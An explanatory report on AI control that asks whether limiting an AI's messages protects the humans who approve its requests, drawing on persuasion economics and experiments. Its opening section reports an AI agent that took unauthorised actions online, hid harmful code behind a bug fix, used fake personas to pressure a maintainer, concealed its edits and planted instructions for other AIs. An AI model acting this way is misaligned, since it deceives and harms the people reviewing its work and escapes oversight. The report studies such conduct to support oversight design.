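In July 2026, an AI agent made a harmful request to a real person during a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse in hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

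In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a change to an open-source project, a program whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. The decision-maker was the project's *maintainer*, who chooses which changes to accept. According to Socket's *UK Cyber Test*, the change contained harmful code that the agent had hidden behind a genuine bug fix. The agent then invented identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the change.

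A student noticed the harmful code and posted a public warning. Two accounts, both controlled by the agent, posted replies arguing in detail that he was wrong. He told Reuters that the replies made him "second-guess" his accusation (NDTV, *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*). He then ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with help from another AI, and confirmed that it was harmful (SC Media, *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*). The maintainer refused the change.

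AISI warns against reading too much into a small number of events under unusual conditions. Faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, and AISI cannot say how well the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. One refusal is also weak evidence of how often maintainers would refuse. AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow and dependent on "human vigilance".

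The maintainer could inspect and run the code. The case for accepting it consisted of a description, some assurances and the support of people who did not exist. The student's experience suggests that seeing only the code would have helped the maintainer, since the agent's words caused the student's doubts and running the code resolved them.

But the maintainer would also have missed the student's warning, which appeared in the same discussion. A filter that hid only the requester's words could have let through one of the agent's accounts, which was posing as an independent reviewer. The agent planned to delay that account's reply so that it would look like independent feedback, according to an extract from AISI's technical report that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. A filter would therefore need a reliable way to establish who was writing.

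The stated purpose of the change would have disappeared too. A reviewer who knows that a change is supposed to stop a crash can ask why it also does something else. Without knowing the purpose, she has to work out which lines belong to the fix, and the fix makes the whole change look useful.

The agent's conduct was a reason for suspicion. When the student challenged it, the agent edited its earlier work to look harmless, and a maintainer who saw only the latest version would not have known about the change. Levy and colleagues note that bad arguments can make an overseer more attentive, so hiding them may remove a warning. They also cite recent research in which people seem quite bad at detecting sabotage, even with an AI's help, so a reviewer who sees only code could easily miss the harmful part.

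Having an AI summarise the discussion for the maintainer might have made matters worse. The agent also planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and obey them, so the summarising AI would have been an obvious target.

### What a request form should contain

A request for database access comes with no code to run, so the form has to direct the engineer to other things she can test. The company could use these fields:

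| Field | Who or what fills it in | How the engineer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact permission, with its start and end | The system that will grant it | She reads the setting that will take effect |
| The fault | A program that copies lines from a protected log | She opens the log around those lines |
| Narrower permissions the AI has tried, and the results | The access log | She repeats the test that failed |
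| Permissions the AI already has, and its recent requests | The permission system | She looks for dangerous combinations |
| What she could not undo afterwards | The person who runs the database | She asks him |
| Support and objections from other people | Staff who have logged in under their own names | She calls them |
| Changes to the request since the AI first made it | A program that stores every version | She compares the versions |
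| The AI's reason, in at most 50 words | The AI | She compares it with the other fields |

The AI writes only the last field. Removing it would protect the engineer from persuasion, but she would lose the stated purpose and anything the designers had not expected, such as the failing disk. Fifty words are enough for the AI to tell her which disk to test. They may also make her more willing to agree without helping her decide well, so the form should label them as the AI's claim and put them after the evidence. Wang and colleagues found that people gave a summary less weight when they had already read the reviews, which supports that order.

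The field for existing permissions shows what the AI already has next to what it is requesting, so the engineer can spot a dangerous combination that people who each read only one piece would miss.

A newcomer can work through the form row by row more easily than he can judge two pages of argument, but he may not understand the log lines or know which combinations are dangerous. He needs a colleague to explain both, and that colleague should work from the records rather than the AI's account of them.

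Blank fields are also useful, because the engineer can draw conclusions from evidence the AI could have supplied but didn't. If the access log contains no attempt with a narrower permission, she can refuse access to the whole database and offer one table for an hour. In a two-page request, the AI could have left out whether it had tried a narrower permission.

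## A model of persuasion with a limited number of messages

A 50-word limit, or a rule that an oracle may answer only yes or no, leaves an AI with fewer messages to choose from. Whether this protects the engineer who decides on its requests depends partly on how well she reasons. One branch of economics assumes that she reasons perfectly, meaning that she knows the AI wants her approval, allows for its bias, and draws the correct conclusion from every message. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a biased sender can often gain by persuading even such a person.

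### A rational engineer and a biased AI

Kamenica and Gentzkow's example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict, but the same numbers can describe requests. Suppose 30 of every 100 requests from the AI that maintains the servers are safe, meaning that the engineer would approve them if she knew all the facts. The other 70 are unsafe. She thinks a wrong approval is as bad as a wrong refusal, so she approves any request that is at least 50% likely to be safe. The AI wants her to approve every request.

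If the AI sends no message, she refuses all 100 requests and is right about 70. If it always tells her the truth, she approves 30 and is right about all 100. The AI gets more approvals by recommending all 30 safe requests and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones.

| The AI's message | Safe requests | Unsafe requests | Chance that the request is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Approve" | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| "Refuse" | 0 | 40 | 0% |

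The engineer knows how the AI chooses its messages, so when she reads "approve", she works out that the request has a 50% chance of being safe. This just meets her standard, and she approves (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that a receiver who is indifferent does what the sender prefers). The AI gets 60 approvals, twice as many as it would get by being honest, and half of them are for unsafe requests.

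The AI cannot do better than this, because at least half of the requests she approves must be safe and there are only 30 safe ones. In general, if a share *p* of requests is safe and she requires a confidence of *T*, the AI can get at most *p*/*T* of all requests approved.

The engineer correctly approves 30 safe requests and refuses 40 unsafe ones. That makes 70 correct decisions, the same number as if she had refused everything. But her mistakes are now 30 approvals of unsafe requests instead of 30 refusals of safe ones, which is worse for customers whose records leak as a result.

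The AI must also be capable of *commitment*, which means that it fixes its reporting rule before it knows whether a particular request is safe, tells the engineer the rule, and cannot depart from it. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor commits by choosing an investigation, such as which forensic tests to run, because the law then requires him to report the full result. An AI would be in a similar position if it chose the test for each request and a program sent the engineer the result. It could pick a test that all safe requests and 3/7 of unsafe ones pass. A trained model that doesn't change between requests also has a fixed rule of a kind, but the engineer can learn it only by finding out which of her approvals were mistakes.

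### One bit is enough for approve or refuse

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can achieve as much by recommending an action as by sending a long message. An engineer who can only approve or refuse needs just two recommendations, which take one bit. If she is rational, the AI therefore gets 60 approvals whether it may write 51 words (about 300 bits) or only "yes" or "no", so the shorter limit gives no protection. If the company allows no message at all, she refuses every request and is again right about 70 of them.

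Checking requests herself may not help the engineer either. Suppose she has a test that catches half of all unsafe requests and never flags a safe one. An AI that knows about the test can recommend 60 unsafe requests along with the 30 safe ones. She catches 30 of the unsafe requests and approves the other 30, so she is still right about only 70 requests. Her test helps only if it catches more than 4/7 of unsafe requests, because then fewer than 30 get past it even if the AI recommends all 70. If it catches 80%, she is right about 86 requests.

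### Decisions with more than two options

*Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2022) studies a sender that can commit in advance to how it chooses messages, but has only *k* messages to choose from. The limit can reduce the sender's influence only if *k* is smaller than both the number of possible situations and the number of actions the decision-maker could take. A limit of two messages can therefore matter only when there are at least three possible situations and at least three actions.

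In a revision of June 2026, Aybas and Turkel also limit how much one more message can be worth. Let V(*k*) be the best average payoff the sender can get with *k* messages, on a scale where its worst outcome is zero. Then:

V(*k*+1) − V(*k*) ≤ 2V(*k*) / (*k* − 1)

To see why, suppose a sender with *k*+1 messages has to give one up. It can arrange the messages in a circle and merge any two neighbours. There are *k*+1 possible merges, and each message takes part in two of them. On average, a merge therefore puts 2/(*k*+1) of the payoff at risk, and the sender can choose one that loses no more than that. Rearranging this gives the bound.

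| Messages available | Bits | Most that one more message can add |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 200% of the current payoff |
| 5 | about 2.3 | 50% |
| 32 | 5 | about 6.5% |

A sixth bit adds 32 messages, and applying the bound once for each allows the payoff to grow to just over four times its previous size. The last row therefore doesn't mean that an AI with 5 bits is nearly as persuasive as one with no limit.

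The full 200% increase could occur at a research institute with five projects. Suppose exactly one project is worth funding, each is equally likely to be that project, and the institute funds a project only if it is at least 60% sure. An AI adviser is trying to get the institute to fund a project, no matter which.

With two messages, the adviser can say "fund A" or "fund nothing". It says "fund A" in the 20% of cases where A is the good project, and in another 13.3% of all cases, where A is not. The recommendation to fund A is then right 60% of the time, so the institute follows it.

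With three messages, the adviser can recommend A, B or C. It recommends the good project if that is one of the three, and otherwise recommends one of them at random. Each recommendation is still right 60% of the time, but now the institute always funds something.

| Messages | How often the institute funds a project | How often the funded project is the good one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | – |
| 2 | 33% of the time | 60% |
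| 3 | Always | 60% |
| 4 | Always | 60% to 80% |
| 5 | Always | 60% to 100% |

A fourth or fifth message doesn't help the adviser, but it may help the institute. An adviser with five messages can name the good project every time and still get its grant. A limit of three rules this out, because the adviser can never recommend D or E. The limit therefore deprives the institute of information it needs without reducing the adviser's influence.

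Credit ratings are a real case of a sender with few messages. Aybas and Turkel cite a study by Griffin and Tang of 916 collateralized debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of debt. On average, a major rating agency gave its top grade, AAA, to 75.5% of each deal, although its own model supported only 63.4%. Aybas and Turkel consider this consistent with a sender that widens its best category as far as buyers will accept. Only 1.3% of the AAA securities issued before April 2007 met the agency's published standard for the grade, so the buyers were probably worse off than the rational engineer, who knows the AI's reporting rule.

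### When the decision-maker gains from a limit

The 2022 version of Aybas and Turkel's paper gives an example where limiting the number of messages can help their recipient. An advertiser's product does not suit 65% of its customers, suits 10% slightly and 25% well. The advertiser knows how well the product suits each customer, and values a click as much as a purchase. Customers click if they are at least two-thirds sure that the product suits them slightly, and buy if they are at least two-thirds sure that it suits them well.

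With three ads, the advertiser uses one to attract clicks, one to attract purchases, and one for customers it doesn't try to persuade. It gets a response from 52.5% of customers, a third of whom have no use for the product. With two ads, it has only one persuasive message, and the response falls to 37.5% of customers. Two-thirds of the people who see the persuasive ad must be well suited to the product. In Aybas and Turkel's solution, slightly suited customers make up most of the remaining third, so only about 7% of the buyers have no use for the product. With the payoffs they chose, going from three ads to two raises the average customer's payoff from about 44 to 56, compared with 70 if customers knew everything.

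But the advertiser would get just as many responses if it filled the remaining third entirely with unsuited customers. The average payoff would then fall to about 31, so customers would be better off with three ads. Aybas and Turkel note that the advertiser's best solution in this example may not be unique. The benefit to customers therefore depends on which of its equally good solutions the advertiser chooses.

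If the sender wants exactly what the decision-maker wants, a limit can only do harm. *Coarse Information Design* (Lyu, Suen and Zhang, 2024) shows how best to use a few messages when more information always helps. The sender should divide the possible answers into ranges, making them narrower where the answer is more likely to fall or where precision matters more. Suppose a repair could take any time from 0 to 12 hours, with every length equally likely, and the harm from an error grows with its square. The best ranges are then equal in width. The engineer's typical error is about 3.5 hours with no message, 1.7 with two possible messages, 0.7 with five and 0.1 with 32, the most that 5 bits allow. A 5-bit limit therefore adds very little error when an honest AI reports a single number.

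### Limiting approvals instead of words

A company can also restrict the engineer. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (Su, Kempe and Subramanian, 2021) begins with a conversation about hiring. Alice asks Bob which of his two former students is stronger, and he replies that both are great and hard to compare. When she says she can interview only one, he admits that Carol is a bit stronger. Bob wants both students to get interviews, but if only one can, he prefers that it be the stronger one.

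Suppose the company lets the engineer approve at most 40 of every 100 requests. If the AI has even a slight preference for getting safe requests approved, it will recommend the 30 safe ones and only 10 unsafe ones. The engineer will then be right about 90 requests instead of 70. With a cap of 30, she would be right about all 100. Su and colleagues prove that when there are two situations and two actions, tightening the cap never hurts a decision-maker who faces a sender with this kind of preference. The cap must be high enough to allow every safe request, so the company needs a good idea of how many there are.

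The result depends heavily on the AI's preferences. An AI that cares only about the number of approvals could fill a cap of 30 with 15 safe and 15 unsafe requests, and the engineer would again make 70 correct decisions. An AI that preferred unsafe approvals would choose such a mixture deliberately. Su and colleagues give an example in which the sender has that preference and a cap leaves the decision-maker very slightly worse off.

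A cap can also backfire when there are three options, even if the sender's interests partly match the decision-maker's. In another of the paper's examples, limiting how often the sender can recommend its favourite option lowers the decision-maker's average payoff from 3 to about 2.83. Without the cap, the sender always reports one of the three situations honestly, but under the cap it does better by blurring that situation with another.

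The engineer can do better without relying on the AI's goodwill if the company makes her apply a stricter standard. If she may approve only requests that are at least 90% likely to be safe, the AI can recommend only about three unsafe requests along with the 30 safe ones. She then decides correctly on about 97 of every 100 requests, although the AI still has its one bit. She has to keep to the rule even when a request looks 60% safe and she would prefer to approve it. If the AI expects her to give way, it will recommend as many unsafe requests as before.

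### Assertions without commitment

Many AIs that make requests cannot commit to a reporting rule, so they can write whatever seems most likely to get a particular request approved. Economists call a message *cheap talk* when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the reader cannot verify it.

If the engineer were more likely to approve a request when the AI wrote "this is safe", the AI would write it on all 100 requests. She would know that only 30 were safe and would ignore the phrase. An AI that always wants approval therefore cannot inform a rational reader by assertion alone, however much it writes. The engineer refuses all 100 requests and is right about 70 of them.

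Cheap talk can still be informative if several actions would give the AI what it wants. Aybas and Turkel's 2026 revision covers senders whose payoff depends only on the action people take. Every message such a sender uses must give it the same payoff, or it would always send the better one. The adviser who does not care which of five projects gets the money meets this condition if it has at least three messages, because each recommendation gets it a grant. With only two messages, one has to mean "fund nothing". The adviser would never send that one, so the institute would ignore the adviser and fund nothing.

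In this case, a limit of two messages removes the adviser's influence, but the institute also loses advice it could have trusted. An adviser with a favourite project, such as one that would give it a faster computer, would name that project every time, so the institute would learn nothing however many messages it allowed.

### Evidence the engineer can check

The AI can also be believed if it can prove that a request is safe. Suppose every safe request comes with a test record that the engineer can verify and the AI cannot fake. The AI can show her the record or keep quiet, and she tells it that she will treat silence as a sign that the request is unsafe. The AI then shows her the records for all 30 safe requests, because otherwise she would refuse them. It has no records for the other 70, so she refuses those. She decides all 100 correctly, even though the AI wants her to approve everything.

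The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. It also works when evidence comes in degrees. Suppose the engineer grants more hours of access the safer a request looks, and verifiable records show that five equally common kinds of request are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% likely to be safe. If the AI never shows a record, she assumes the average, 50%. The AI therefore gains by showing the 90% records, which lowers the average for the rest to 40%. It then gains by showing the 70% and 50% records too, which lowers the average for the rest to 20%. The AI then also shows the 30% records, so the engineer knows that any request without a record is 10% likely to be safe.

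The argument depends on her knowing that the AI has the evidence. If half of the safe requests have no record, silence could mean that a request is unsafe or that nobody ran the test. She approves the 15 safe requests that have records. Of the 85 requests without records, only 15 are safe, or about 18%, so she refuses them all. She decides 85 requests correctly but refuses 15 safe ones because the AI had no way to prove they were safe.

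She also has to receive the evidence, which takes bandwidth. A limit on messages does the most harm here. If the AI may send only "yes" or "no", it cannot show her a test record and is back to cheap talk.

| What the AI can do | Safe requests approved | Unsafe requests approved | Correct decisions out of 100 | After a cut to one bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only assert that a request is safe | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
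| Commit to a reporting rule | 30 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Show checkable evidence | 30 | 0 | 100 | 70, unless she can find the evidence herself |

Instead of including evidence in its message, the AI can name a log line for the engineer to open, or a program can attach the records automatically, as in the request form. But if no record can prove that the AI will not keep a copy of the customer data, letting the AI say more will not help, and a rational engineer will decide based on how often such requests turn out well.

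### What the model leaves out

Kamenica (2019), a survey of this research, defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information rather than by changing people's incentives, for example through payments or threats. In the original model, the sender cannot change the decision-maker's payoffs, so it cannot bribe or threaten her. The model also assumes that she never gets tired, enjoys compliments or makes mistakes in her calculations.

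People who wrote about boxing worried about these weaknesses, and a one-bit limit leaves an AI almost no way to exploit them. The finding that one bit gives the AI its full power therefore does not justify letting it write freely to a tired engineer. Experiments are needed to measure how much a limit helps with real people, and one has tested an AI persuader held to human length and speed.

The model also assumes that the engineer knows how many requests are safe, and a small error can lead her to many wrong decisions. Suppose she believes that 40 of every 100 are safe when the true number is 30. The AI can then recommend all the safe requests and two-thirds of the unsafe ones, and she will still think that half of its recommendations are safe. She approves about 77 requests, 47 of them unsafe, and is right about only 53 of the 100. If she had ignored the AI and refused everything, she would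 have been right about 70. A one-bit limit does not prevent this, because the AI needs only the word "approve" to exploit her mistake.

Real requests are also harder to sort into kinds. A participant in a LessWrong discussion also titled *Bayesian persuasion* expected that in most cases nobody could define the full set of possible situations, which the model requires. The engineer can list two outcomes, safe and unsafe, but she may have no idea how likely either is for a kind of request she has never seen. Without that figure, she cannot work out how much the AI's recommendation should change her mind.

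## An experiment that held an AI persuader to human length and speed

Real people skim, get tired and lose track of arguments, so a limit on an AI's messages might protect them more than it would protect a perfectly rational engineer. Hackenburg and colleagues tested one such limit as part of four experiments they ran between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

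### AI against trained human persuaders

In the first three experiments, people recruited online rated their agreement with one of ten proposals for British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a person or an AI that argued for the proposal, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, with six messages from each side. A control group instead chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion as the extra agreement in the group that heard the arguments compared with the control group.

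The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters. All had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000 on top of a bonus for each conversation.

The AI still beat the debaters, so 43 of them came back for coaching before the second experiment. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved opinion, and see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, and that rise could be chance.

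| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the proposals | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Coached elite debaters | About 8 more hours, with the coaching tool | 9.7 |
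| AI without limits | Instructions to argue with information | 13.9 |

The AI figure is the average for the first two experiments. The most persuasive of the 275 people who argued in those experiments moved opinion by an estimated 9.9 points, well below the AI figure.

### Short messages and slow replies

In the first experiment, the AI averaged 294 words a reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. Because of this advantage, Hackenburg and colleagues added a group to the second experiment that talked to an AI constrained to targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per reply.

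A program could add the delay, but the AI models followed instructions about length only loosely. Hackenburg and colleagues corrected for this by giving each model a new target every day:

target = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

*E* is the intended average length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of conversations already collected. If *E* was 51 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first half, its target for the second half would be (51 − 30) / 0.5, or 42 words. The final average was 55 words. Because the limit applied to the average, some messages could be much longer.

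Limiting the AI to human length and speed reduced its effect on opinion by 4.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5), or about 30% of the unconstrained AI's 13.9-point effect. The estimated difference between the constrained AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations had almost the same number of exchanges with the limit (6.4) as without it (6.5).

The constrained AI wrote about 350 words per conversation, compared with about 1,900 for the unconstrained AI. The constrained AI was only 30% less persuasive, despite writing more than 80% fewer words.

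### How much this says about requests

The experiment is good evidence that a limit on length and speed can weaken an AI persuader. But the constrained AI still moved opinion about twice as far as an ordinary person did, so this limit is not enough for a company that would not want a champion debater arguing for every request to open its customer database.

The experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show which of them had the effect. This matters in practice because a delay removes no information. If most of the effect came from the 92-second delay, because people had time to think or lose interest, the engineer could receive the AI's full explanation and wait before deciding. Adding two groups, one reading short, fast replies and the other long, slow ones, would separate the effects of length and speed.

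There is some evidence on each part. If long, fast messages worked by leaving people no time to object, their effect should fade sooner than that of human persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI had kept at least as large a share, which counts a little against the idea that speed was decisive. (An engineer usually decides within hours, when the effect is still near its largest.)

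*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) changed only the length of an AI's messages. The AI tried to persuade Americans who believed a conspiracy theory that it was false. It lowered their belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale when it wrote freely, and by 13.8 points when it was told to be as short as possible while still persuasive, which halved the number of words. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so it does not show that shorter messages were more persuasive. It does suggest that a company could halve the length of an AI's messages without much changing their influence.

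The limit was also far looser than those in any of the oracle designs. The constrained AI could send roughly 2,000 bits in a conversation, at about 6 bits per word, compared with one bit for a yes-or-no answer. Even the request form, with its single field of 50 words, allows only a seventh as much text and no replies. The experiment therefore cannot show what these stricter limits would achieve.

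The participants' task also differed from the engineer's. They gave opinions on public policies they were not responsible for, and they had no records to check those opinions against. They did not know they were talking to an AI, and it was not requesting anything for itself. The engineer knows that the server AI is requesting her approval, but it is uncertain how much this knowledge would protect her. *Just the Facts* found no detectable loss of influence when people knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, but *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing persuasive intent made a chatbot less persuasive.

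Approving a request is also an action, and AI's effect on opinions is a poor predictor of its effect on actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. A limit could therefore make the engineer think less well of a request without making her less likely to approve it.

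That conclusion may be too pessimistic for the engineer's case. The AI won its extra signatures mainly from people who already supported the cause but needed prompting, while it changed opinions most among people who did not already support it. An engineer who doubts a request has to change her mind before she approves it. An engineer already inclined to approve is more like the petition signers, and the experiment with short messages may be a poor guide for her.

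### Facts as the source of persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues think the unconstrained AI won because it could fit more factual claims into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims, compared with about 12 for the constrained AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. People who talked to the constrained AI rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. They rated how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation only 6 or 7 points lower, and they found it more human than the unconstrained AI.

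The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness. Judging by the size of their improvement, the coached debaters made only about 4.6 claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as an AI that made 12. They may have chosen better claims, or done something else that a count of claims doesn't measure.

Larger experiments from the previous year support the main idea. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes how 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. Each AI received one of eight instructions at random. An AI told to provide facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the AI to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to begin by drawing out the participant's own views, was less effective than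 telling it only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to what the AI knew about a participant added less than half a point.

On average, each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between all the versions tested. At that rate, the constrained AI would have lost 7.5 points by making 25 fewer claims, but it lost only 4.2, most likely because the first few claims in a conversation persuade more than the thirtieth. If so, a mild limit mostly removes claims that add little persuasion, and only a severe limit removes most of the AI's influence.

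An AI can also fit more claims into fewer words. The unconstrained AI made about one claim every 52 words, and the constrained AI made one every 29. When the AI in *Just the Facts* had to be brief, it wrote 52% fewer words but made only 32% fewer claims, mostly because it cut its friendly remarks. Newer models may fit in even more claims. The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the 2025 experiments, with the same instructions. A word limit that a company sets for one model may therefore be too generous for its successor.

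### Losing true and false claims together

If much of an AI's persuasiveness comes from the facts it gives, a length limit reduces both its influence and the information it provides. Measurements now support this information-loss objection. Fact-checking in the 2025 experiments rated 81% of the persuasive claims as accurate, which makes the loss more serious than if most had been false.

The instruction to provide facts made the AI more informative but less reliable. Under this instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and about 62% were accurate. Under the other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. That is roughly 16 true claims and 10 false ones, compared with at most 8 true and about 2 false. Cutting the longer conversations back to ten claims would remove most of the false claims and half of the true ones.

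Participants could not tell true claims from false ones. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had "lied or made things up". False claims made people feel they had learned something just as much as true ones did. The 12-point fall in how much people said they had learned therefore overstates the useful information they lost, by an unknown amount.

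False claims don't seem to be especially persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, since the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But they also found no sign in their other data that false claims added to persuasion beyond raising the total number of claims.

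For the server request, the 25 claims that a length limit removes might include the AI's discovery of a failing disk, or its false assurance that no narrower permission would work. The limit applies whether or not a claim is true, and the AI chooses which claims to keep. An AI that wants the engineer to decide well will keep the claim about the disk, but one that wants access will keep the false assurance, so a length limit helps least when the AI's motives are bad.

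The same conflict is sharper when an AI may not use facts. In *Just the Facts*, an AI barred from using evidence or reasoning turned to stories and appeals to feeling, and lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 3.8 points instead of 10.9. A rule against facts would remove about two-thirds of an AI's influence, at least on that subject. But the AI in that experiment was usually right, and the people it failed to persuade went on believing something false. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) also found that AI models persuaded voters mainly with relevant facts and evidence, not all of it accurate.

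These policy experiments can't show whether a limit made people better or worse at judging, because the proposals had no agreed right answer. The 30% is a loss of influence. To measure the loss of information as well, researchers need questions with correct answers.

### One message instead of a conversation

A company could allow the AI only one message, without limiting its length. The 2025 experiments compared a single persuasive message of 200 words to a conversation. The conversation moved opinion 2.9 points further with GPT-4o and 3.6 points further with GPT-4.5. The single message had about 71% of the conversation's effect with GPT-4o and 66% with GPT-4.5.

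*Just the Facts* reports a similar result for conspiracy theories. One message that addressed the participant's own reasons had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation, though the true figure could be from 58% to 101%.

Restricting an AI to a single message removes perhaps a fifth to a third of its influence, about as much as the limit on length and speed. Part of that reduction may come from the lower word count rather than the lack of replies, since a typical conversation is much longer than a 200-word message. It would be wrong to add the two reductions and expect one 50-word message to remove 60% of the influence, because both limits probably work partly by reducing the number of claims.

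With short messages, the engineer can still ask about the one point that worries her, while a single message may give her a longer explanation but leave her question unanswered. An expert who knows what to ask would probably prefer the short messages, and a newcomer the longer explanation.

### Checking the claims

One objection is that the company should remove false claims instead of cutting words. If someone checked each claim before the engineer read it, she would still get the information, and the AI would lose only the influence that rested on falsehoods.

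In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested a simple restriction, an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for it or against it. When it was allowed to lie, the AI raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against. When told to be truthful, it raised belief by 4.6 points and lowered it by 11.0. This is a much better result than a word limit could give, because the instruction removed most of the misleading influence while preserving most of the useful influence.

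Part of the improvement came from the AI's cooperation. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory truthfully, it did not do so, and often argued against the theory instead. An AI that requests access to a database may not cooperate in this way. With a different prompt that allowed invented evidence, more than 80% of the claims that Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro made for conspiracy theories were false. The company would need a checker that does not depend on the AI's honesty.

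Such a checker can find more evidence about some claims than about others. Costello and colleagues used an AI with web access to rate claims, which suits public subjects such as the moon landings. The web can't confirm that the server AI tried a narrower permission last night, but a colleague can check the access log. A length limit does help with this kind of checking. If each claim takes five minutes to check, the 37 claims in an unconstrained conversation take about three hours, while the 12 in a constrained one take an hour.

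True statements can still mislead. When the truthful AI did argue for the conspiracy theory, it was 64% as influential as when it could lie, because it picked suggestive facts and left out their context. The server AI could likewise write, "Both earlier repairs of this fault used the whole database," and omit that one table would have been enough. A checker who verified only the claims in the message would approve it.

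Somebody therefore has to look for what the AI left out, and a word limit makes that harder, because an AI with only 50 words may have omitted it just for lack of space.

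## Experiments on advice with and without reasons

The quality of a chess move doesn't depend on what people think of it, and a strong program can usually judge it. Researchers can therefore use chess to test whether people decide better when an adviser may give reasons or when it may give only an answer, which opinions about policy cannot settle. Miller and colleagues, who proposed practising with chess programs that secretly aim to make the player lose, described a test that could compare the two kinds of advice.

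### A chess adviser that may want the player to lose

In their test, the player faces an opponent of about equal strength and has one adviser, which plays far better than either. A random draw makes the adviser friendly or hostile, and the player knows the odds but not the result. Before each move, the adviser sends one move, several moves, or moves with a justification, depending on the version of the test. The player can choose a move before reading the message and then may only keep it or switch to a move the adviser named, which shows whether the advice has any influence. Programs would play every role at first because training the advisers takes millions of games. People could take over as players later.

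The most important result would be the share of friendly advisers below which the player does best to ignore all advice. Miller and colleagues would consider a threshold of 40% worse news about future oracles than one of 20%. A simplified case shows what moves the threshold. Suppose a friendly suggestion adds as much to the player's chance of winning as a hostile one takes away. If the player follows a share *a* of friendly suggestions and a share *b* of hostile ones, then:

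threshold = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

| Friendly suggestions followed | Hostile suggestions followed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 75% | 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 60% | 40% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% |

The two middle rows have the same threshold. An explanation that makes the player follow more friendly and hostile suggestions, in the same proportion, does not protect against a hostile adviser. To do that, it has to make hostile suggestions easier to tell from friendly ones.

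The threshold also depends on how well the player would do alone. Miller and colleagues imagine a prize behind one of *N* doors, and only the adviser knows which one. A guess succeeds one time in *N*, so listening is better than guessing whenever the chance that the adviser is friendly is above 1/*N*, or 20% with five doors. A chess player in a hopeless position likewise has little to lose by listening. Miller and colleagues want to exclude such cases, because following advice in them shows desperation rather than judgement.

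If the best strategy were to ignore the adviser altogether, that would be bad news for anyone hoping to use an oracle of unknown loyalty. If it were to follow only advice the player understands, comprehensible reasons might be the key to using such an oracle safely. If the threshold were the same with justifications as with moves alone, designers could leave out the justifications without losing anything.

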